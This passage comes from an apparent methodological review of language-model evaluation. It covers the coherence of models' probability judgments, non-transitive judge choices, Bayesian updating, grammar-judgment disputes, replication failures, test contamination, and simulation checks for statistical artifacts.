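The conjunction fallacy is also hard to explain with the model. The model distorts A and "A and B" by the same rule, so their average estimates stay in the right order and the fallacy should occur less than half the time. In the best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, about 85% of participants rated it more likely that a woman named Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. The model can predict a rate above 50% if memory is noisier for conjunctions. With *d* at 10% for A and 15% for "A and B", true values of 30% and 28% produce average estimates of 34% and 34.6%. But the extra noise is an added assumption that needs its own evidence.

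### Do language models give coherent probabilities?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 questions about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into eight formulas that should equal zero. Some formulas add and subtract equal numbers of terms, as in Costello and Watts's test. Others add one or two more than they subtract. The noisy-memory model predicts averages of 0, *d* and 2*d* for the three types. The language models showed this pattern, as people had in earlier experiments, and the larger models deviated less from zero.

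Random errors that average out to zero could not produce these deviations, but errors that pull every answer toward 50% could. Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation, the *Bayesian Sampler*, in which a reasoner imagines *N* cases and adds *β* extra successes and *β* extra failures before taking the share. (Laplace's rule is the version with *β* = 1.) The average estimate is:

(NP + β)/(N + 2β)

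This is the noisy-memory formula with *d* equal to β/(N + 2β), so both explanations predict the same average answers. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't clearly favor either one, and that a model that gave the same answer to every question would deviate similarly. If it always answered 50%, the formulas with one extra term would give 50 points and those with two would give 100. The pattern therefore shows that the answers were incoherent but doesn't explain why. The prompt also allowed only a number as a reply, so the models could not work anything out in writing first.

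Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated noise from lasting incoherence in seven newer models. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a report's source is careful rather than careless. It also estimates that the report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if not. The overall chance that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the value implied by its other answers. The gaps are in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. A direct answer of 80% in this example would give a gap of 0.34. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

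Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. A gap that changes from one wording to the next is noise, and one that stays in the same direction is persistent. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted it:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise variance/3

| Model | Average gap, all questions | Noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
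|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but asking GLM several times and averaging the answers would remove more of its incoherence. Four models have persistent gaps that are statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-6.1 Sol is one of them, even though it has the smallest average gap, because its answers are so stable that the test can detect even a slight inconsistency. Grok's estimated persistent gap is more than twice as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's but is not statistically significant, so a list of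 the models that "failed" would be misleading.

The standard suits the task well because the rule holds whatever someone believes about the source. The correction removes noise that averages out across wordings, but not noise that pulls every estimate toward 50%, which would count as persistent.

Every model was nearly coherent when the question stated all the numbers and had a simple structure. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence stated in words such as "usually", where Haiku's average gap reached 0.80. Potash also knew the true probability for each question, and larger gaps came with larger errors in every model (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Users can still use the gap to spot unreliable answers without knowing the right ones.

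### Cycles in models' choices

When a language model judges other models, cycles in its choices can make their ranking depend on which model they are compared with. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted cycles in a judge's choices between three models' answers to the same instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% whichever models it compared.

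Xu and colleagues did not calculate how many cycles noise alone would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, which fits their suggestion that the model could not tell good answers from bad ones. That is a serious fault in a judge, but it is not a cyclical preference. GPT-4-Turbo's rate is below the 10% in the essay example, so a judge with a consistent ranking and some noise could easily produce it. When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models.

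In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did compare cycles with a noise baseline. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit. They repeated each comparison with four prompts and with the two items in both orders.

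The baseline assumes that each item has a fixed score and that every choice adds the same kind of random noise. Under those assumptions, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than either of those rates. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than the baseline allowed, and the violations remained significant when the researchers analyzed each prompt and order separately.

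Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices is too strong, because noise can be greater for some items than for others. Suppose a model has exact populations for city B (500,000) and city C (400,000), but only a rough estimate for city A (600,000, give or take 300,000). It will always choose B over C, but it will choose A over C only about 75% of the time. This breaks the rule, even though the model has one ranking and its best estimates are in the right order.

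The researchers did find some cycles in majority choices, which unequal noise would not normally produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Like Regenwetter and colleagues, who studied people, Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles by a mixture of consistent rankings. Their mixture model often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of AI model and task, the mixture contained only one ranking, so some of the violations must have another cause.

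Whether a model is at fault for using several rankings depends on the task. City populations have one correct order, so a model that switches between orders makes mistakes. When it ranks jokes, switching may just reflect different tastes. Even then, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives only one answer and may not realize that the next could come from a different ranking.

### Do models update as Bayesians?

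A *Bayesian* learner starts with some expectations and revises them by the rules of probability as data arrive. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models learn from the data in a prompt this way. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and expects heads 60% of the time. Generating more flips itself teaches it nothing new about the coin, so its expectation for a flip far in the future should still average 60%. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. If the average drifts toward 70%, the model is treating its own output as evidence about the coin.

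The researchers showed six models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had them continue the sequence for 25 or 100 flips. They ran the same procedure on a simulated Bayesian learner to measure how much drift chance would produce, which is the right baseline. Over 25 flips, most of the models stayed within the simulated range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, the models fell outside it more often. Most also failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve.

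The longer runs are weaker evidence about how the models learn, because small errors accumulate, as they do in long puzzles. A 1% chance of losing the pattern at each flip becomes a 22% chance over 25 flips and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and rely mostly on short runs because of it.

The standard also assumes that the order of the data does not matter. That is true of coin flips, but a Bayesian who suspected that the coin was changing over time would fail the test too. Gupta and colleagues found that models broadly update on coin flips as probability theory requires. They left this assumption out of their test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

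*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models are not exactly Bayesian and measures how much this harms their predictions. It measures loss in bits, where predicting one fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss per flip was 0.020 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian's, and the 14B version's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

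These losses are small, but after 256 flips almost any learner that tracks frequencies would predict well. The comparison with few observations is more informative. In that comparison, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a learner that used only the frequencies so far.

Chlon and colleagues openly replace the original question with another, and which question matters depends on the use. Extra prediction loss is the better measure for predicting the next item from real data. But Falck and colleagues also considered a company that, halfway through a drug trial, uses a model to fill in the remaining patients' data to help decide whether to stop early. Drift could change that decision, and a low loss on the next real patient would not rule out drift.

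### Grammar judgments by people and models

When researchers judge AI systems against people, the main question is whether both took the same test. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct. The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight points of grammar, such as the order of adjectives. Each model judged each sentence 10 times.

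The models were right only 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. Since half the sentences were grammatical, the published rates are enough to calculate how often each model accepted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 51% |
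| davinci3 | 56% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 68% |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences slightly more often than ungrammatical ones, so they had some sensitivity to grammar. Eighty native English speakers judged the ungrammatical sentences much more accurately than the models did and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

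The people had some advantages over the models. Each person saw only one type of sentence, while the models got all eight types mixed together. Each person also saw the same 10 sentences 10 times, and their accuracy improved as they went along. The researchers excluded 14 people who had misjudged any of the very easy sentences included to check attention. The remaining people had therefore all passed a short grammar test, though it was so easy that this selection probably made little difference.

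Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalyzed the experiment by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, rather than asking the models for judgments. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar. The GPT-3 models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability nearly every time, except in sentences with one clause nested inside another. People had also done badly on those sentences, with 47% accuracy.

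Hu and colleagues then compared the probabilities with the human responses. The more improbable a sentence was relative to its partner, the less often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Some correlation is inevitable if both the models and people usually distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so these figures do not show that the models track finer differences. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of sentence would test that.

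The original prompts for people and models had also differed. People had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions people had seen, the bias toward "yes" disappeared for every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, but the two GPT-3 models, davinci2 and davinci3, still performed close to chance.

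Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one. They looked for a probability cutoff that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but even the best cutoff classified only 58–60% correctly, about the same as in the original study.

That test is unfair to the models, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A long grammatical sentence is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one, so even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would have no probability cutoff that cleanly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Pairing the sentences removes this problem. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people never did the paired task, which is easier. For someone who judges 84% of single sentences correctly, standard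 detection theory predicts about 92% correct when choosing between two. Asking people to choose between the paired sentences would give a fair comparison.

In their reply, Leivada and colleagues also question the scoring of the new answers. One model had completed a sentence with "and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted the final "C" as a judgment that the sentence was correct. Leivada and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were, so we can't tell how much they affected the scores.

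An outside review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), concludes that the original negative findings "should be strongly qualified". The two sides mostly measured different things. The probabilities the GPT-3 models assigned distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the models did not reliably answer a question about grammar. Their answers matter to someone who wants to use such a model to check essays, while the probabilities may matter more to a linguist studying what can be learned from text.

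### Practice and the quality of human baselines

Andrew Lampinen (2024) studied a similar mismatch in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* Earlier research had found that people handled nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less material than the people's training, the models did better than the people had. A reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

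*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools that the models get. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had.

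Many tests have no human data, and their designers assume that people would give the official answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* by giving 117 people 30 questions from each of nine tests of social, moral and commonsense judgment. On average, their responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, the figure was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

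Individuals can disagree with an answer that the majority accepts, so 30% disagreement does not mean that 30% of the official answers are wrong. Each question received about 10 responses. If each person had an independent 70% chance of agreeing with an official answer, most of a group of nine would agree with it 90% of the time. The participants also rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one, which may have changed some of their answers. Even so, a model that scores 70% may be doing as well as a typical person, and one that scores 95% is probably matching the test writers' judgments more closely than people in general do.

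People can disagree about simple facts. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about 20% of people think 400 is "more even" than 798. A researcher who wants a reliable assistant should count that answer as an error if a model gives it, but one who wants to simulate people might not.

### A human-like fallacy that holds up

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on logic problems whose answers a computer can check. They used a psychological theory, the *Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, to generate 383 problems where it predicts people will make a particular mistake. According to the theory, people treat a statement containing "or" as a question and the next piece of information as a hint about the answer, so they discard alternatives too early.

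In one problem, either cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The dust is then said to grant immortality. It does not follow that the mercury affects spirits, although that inference is tempting. The first alternative could be the true one, with the dust both transmuting and granting immortality. The conclusion still does not follow if "or" means "one or the other but not both". It would follow only if the dust could not have both properties, and the problem does not include that restriction.

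On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time. Grading is unlikely to explain this. Another language model translated the conclusions into symbols, and a logic program then checked them. The researchers found no mistakes in a sample of the translations. The prompt also stated that possibly nothing followed, so the models did not have to draw a conclusion. The substances and creatures were invented, so the models were probably not repeating memorized answers.

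The failure is therefore real, but 40.6% doesn't measure how well models reason in general, because the researchers kept only problems that should cause a fallacy. It also doesn't show a limit that all models share, since the best one scored 91.7%. The researchers asked for succinct answers and limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of reasoning, so some of the others might have done better if allowed to write more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may also do better.

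Richardson and colleagues emphasize that more capable models made a larger share of their mistakes in the way the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.36 between that share and a public rating of the models. This correlation is weaker evidence than the failure itself, because its p-value is 0.027 and many of the 38 models come from the same few developers, so they are not independent cases. They found no correlation between the rating and overall accuracy, but with 38 models the data are compatible with a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction.

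They also reversed the order of the premises, which can prevent such fallacies in people. With the order reversed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, correctly answered half of the problems on which it had committed a fallacy. But this figure includes only problems that the model got wrong the first time, so regression to the mean could explain part of the improvement. Rerunning the same problems in the original order would show how much.

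No people took this test, so "human-like" here means that the mistakes match a theory of human reasoning. There is some experimental support for the theory. In a similar problem about playing cards, 60% of people drew the conclusion the theory predicts. Giving the 383 problems to people would show whether they make the same mistakes as the models, and how often.

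## Surveys and replications: how common the faults are

Critics reanalyzed GSM-Symbolic and the puzzle experiments because they suspected something was wrong, so those cases cannot show how common such faults are. Reviews of many papers provide better evidence, although most count missing safeguards rather than false conclusions.

### How often safeguards are missing

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers that introduced new benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers accepted 445. Only 16.0% of these, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 81% relied partly on exact matching to grade answers, which can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it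 is.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Reviewers coded 46 of the articles twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they agreed roughly 76% of the time. They probably agreed more often about whether a paper contains a statistical test than about whether its definitions are contested, but the average over all questions doesn't show this. The review also leaves out papers that use an existing benchmark to argue that models cannot reason.

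Significance tests were often missing even before chatbots. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 14 papers with results on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Most reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used trends in the other papers' results to predict what a test would have found. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power, and that about 51% would have been significant.

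The smallest test sets had the least statistical power. On WNLI, which had 147 questions, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 percentage points for a statistical test to have 80% power. The average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. But on six of the nine test sets that Card and colleagues list, the average claimed improvement was large enough to detect reliably.

Recent audits have also had mixed results. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) took the margins reported in nine papers on methods that automatically improve AI agents, and calculated how many independent runs of each method it would take to detect them. Detecting the median margin of 3.4 points would take 5 to 23 runs, depending on the benchmark. Detecting a margin of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181, because a gap a third as large takes about nine times as many runs.

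By contrast, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found little evidence of undersized tests in research on models shrunk to run more cheaply. Five of the 16 claims had too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 used test sets large enough for a margin of 2 percentage points, which the audit calls a weak test. The last used 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough under a slightly different assumption about how often the two models disagree.

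Analysts also have to decide how to count runs that crash. An agent that solves 63 of 100 tasks and crashes on 10 scores 63% if crashes count as failures and 70% if they are excluded. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. When they regraded saved outputs, changing only the reporting rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

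Some counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. But Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, and two of the nine categories were for papers with unsuitable or failed measures of agreement. The measure is also irrelevant when a program grades every answer by a fixed rule, since there is no second grader to agree with.

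### Does a missing test mean a false conclusion?

*The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on openly released models, acknowledges that "an untested claim may still be true". If accuracy drops by 40 points on 100 questions, a significance test would add little, but a drop of 3 points could easily be chance.

Finding out how many conclusions are false requires testing them. *The novelty exposed* cites as an example Narang and colleagues (2021), who used one shared implementation to test many proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Most of the changes did not improve performance in that implementation.

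*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits seven claims and assumptions from its own evaluation of whether models describe the structure of a prompt consistently. Only one remained strongly supported, and the researchers found every failure without collecting new data. One team's audit doesn't show how the average paper would fare, but it suggests that readers could find many such problems if researchers published their raw results.

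### Repeating published experiments

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) repeated five well-known experiments on how changes to a prompt affect a model's accuracy. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 150 questions from each of five benchmarks. They picked the questions by hand to avoid flawed ones.

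| Change to the prompt | Original claim | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 36% average improvement | no average change |
| Telling the model it is an expert | better answers 48.5% of the time | +1%, not significant |
| Adding an emotional appeal | 115% improvement | +1%, not significant |
| Repeating the question | 2.5–2.9% improvement | significant only for the two Llama 3 models |
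| Describing the user as uneducated | less accurate answers | −1%, not significant |

The replications used newer models and different questions, so they do not show that the original results were wrong. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, so the instruction adds little. This explanation works less well for GPT-3.5, which often answered without showing its reasoning and still did not improve when given the instruction.

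The tests of individual models had low power. With 150 questions, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would be significant only about 20% of the time. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on one benchmark rose by 8.67 percentage points when it was told to think step by step, and even that was not significant. The combined results include 4,500 answers for each prompt, so they are good evidence against gains anywhere near 36% for these models and questions, but not against gains of a point or two.

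Repeating an experiment exactly is often impossible because companies retire their models. By August 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were no longer available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which drew on 85 software engineering papers, describes studies that used retired models or did not specify the model version. If a result disappears with a newer version, researchers may be unable to tell whether the original study was wrong or the model changed.

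### How a survey of failures treats disputed results

Many readers will learn about these studies from surveys, which may not mention the reanalyses. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, cite GSM-Symbolic among studies that change superficial details of a problem, such as names. They write that such changes don't alter the task's meaning, so drops in accuracy "reveal critical robustness issues". Their main text mentions neither reanalysis. Długosz and colleagues' paper may have come out too late to include, but Ivanova and colleagues published theirs in 2025.

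The survey's next section does include one of the critics' explanations, that models quickly fail at arithmetic as the numbers get larger. GSM-Symbolic's variants had larger numbers than the originals, but Song and colleagues do not connect the two findings.

They give the puzzle dispute slightly more attention. After reporting the "accuracy collapse", they add that Lawsen criticized the experimental design and suggested it may have unfairly affected the results. They do not mention that some of the puzzles had no solution, or that much of Lawsen's argument about space was mistaken.

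The survey is more careful about change over time in other areas. For example, it reports that newer models pass many standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs that GPT-3 failed, though small changes to the questions can still cause errors. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the literature may overrepresent some kinds of failure. They say research often starts with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure and leads to larger studies. A test that every model passes is less likely to lead to a paper, so a collection of published failures cannot show how often models fail.

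### Errors that make models look better

The opposite errors are also common. The 115% improvement from emotional appeals came from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who tried 11 phrases such as "This is very important to my career". Vaugrante and colleagues found that the study had emphasized the results of the best phrase. They calculated from its published figures that the average improvement over all the phrases was 4.42% on BIG-Bench tasks.

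Even if every prompt works equally well, the best of several scores will usually be too high, because luck helps determine which score is highest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing the best version of a system and reporting its score on the questions used to choose it inflated the score by 1.5 points with 3 versions and by 4.0 points with 50. Scoring the chosen version on separate questions kept the error within 0.4 points.

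Developers can cause this inflation unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared embedding models' published scores with their scores across a range of plausible prompts. For most models, the published score was above the median.

Models can also score too high because the test questions were in their training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on models whose training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. The copies raised scores on the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of models trained without the test, however many copies the training data had contained.

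GPT-4 also showed evidence of leakage. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2023 that it scored perfectly on a set of coding problems published before September 5, 2021, and zero on later ones. Without leakage, such a sharp drop would require the later problems to be much harder.

Corrections for leakage can understate a model's ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that answered a programming problem and then recited the next four in the test, including a typo. It proposes a score that counts every leaked question the researchers detect as wrong. This removes credit for memorized answers, but also for questions the model could have solved anyway. A model that can solve 70% of the questions unaided would score 56% if 20% had leaked.

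### Running the analysis on a reasoner without the fault

An analyst can catch many statistical artifacts with a simulation. The analyst first writes down the result expected if the alleged fault is absent, then simulates a reasoner without the fault, runs the unchanged analysis on its answers, and compares the result with both the written value and the real data.

Suppose a model answers 60 questions, ten on each of six topics, and gets 45 right, or 75%. Its worst topic is dates, with 4 right out of 10. The analyst expects a model with no weak topic to get about 7.5 right on each, and concludes that this model cannot reason about dates. A standard test seems to support this conclusion, because a model with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly would get 4 or fewer right out of 10 only 2% of the time.

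```
function analyze(answers):
    return the lowest of the six topic scores

observed = analyze(real_answers)             # 4 out of 10

repeat 10,000 times:
    fake_answers = 60 answers, ten per topic,
                   each right with probability 0.75
    add analyze(fake_answers) to results

print average of results                     # about 5.7
print share of results <= observed           # about 0.11
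```

The simulated model is equally good at every topic, but its lowest score averages 5.7, not 7.5. In 11% of runs, the lowest score is 4 or less. The standard test gave 2% because it treated dates as a topic chosen in advance, when the analyst had picked it for its low score. The simulation accounts for this by picking the lowest-scoring topic in every run.

The 11% depends on the assumed accuracy. It would be 25% if the model had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and 4% if it had an 80% chance. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the 60 real results among the topics, so that the number of correct answers is always 45. It gives about 7%.

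The model may still have trouble with dates. To find out how often the analysis would detect a real weakness, the analyst can build one into the simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend for calculating power. If the model's true accuracy were 50% on dates and 80% on everything else, its overall accuracy would still be 75%. The result would be significant only if the lowest score were 3 or less, which would happen about 18% of the time. Asking 60 new questions about dates would almost certainly reveal a weakness that large.

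### What the simulation cannot catch

The simulation treats the answers as independent. If the ten questions about dates are variants of one problem, very low scores will be more common than in the simulation. The analyst also has to simulate every choice that affected the result. If the analyst tried several ways of sorting the questions into topics and kept the one that gave the most striking result, the simulation must do the same.

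A wrong normative standard goes unnoticed because the analyst builds it into the simulated reasoner. For example, an analyst who thinks 50% is the right answer even for a coin of unknown bias will simulate a reasoner that always answers 50%, and will still mark a model as wrong when it correctly applies Laplace's rule.

The simulation cannot detect a faulty answer key either, because the simulated model is never given the questions. If four of the ten official answers about dates were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 6 out of 10. A simulation would also not have shown that some of the river crossings were unsolvable.

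*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI system that checked 168 benchmarks and found serious problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions, software conflicts and wrong answers. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects that human reviewers had missed in ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12, some of which made tasks impossible to solve.
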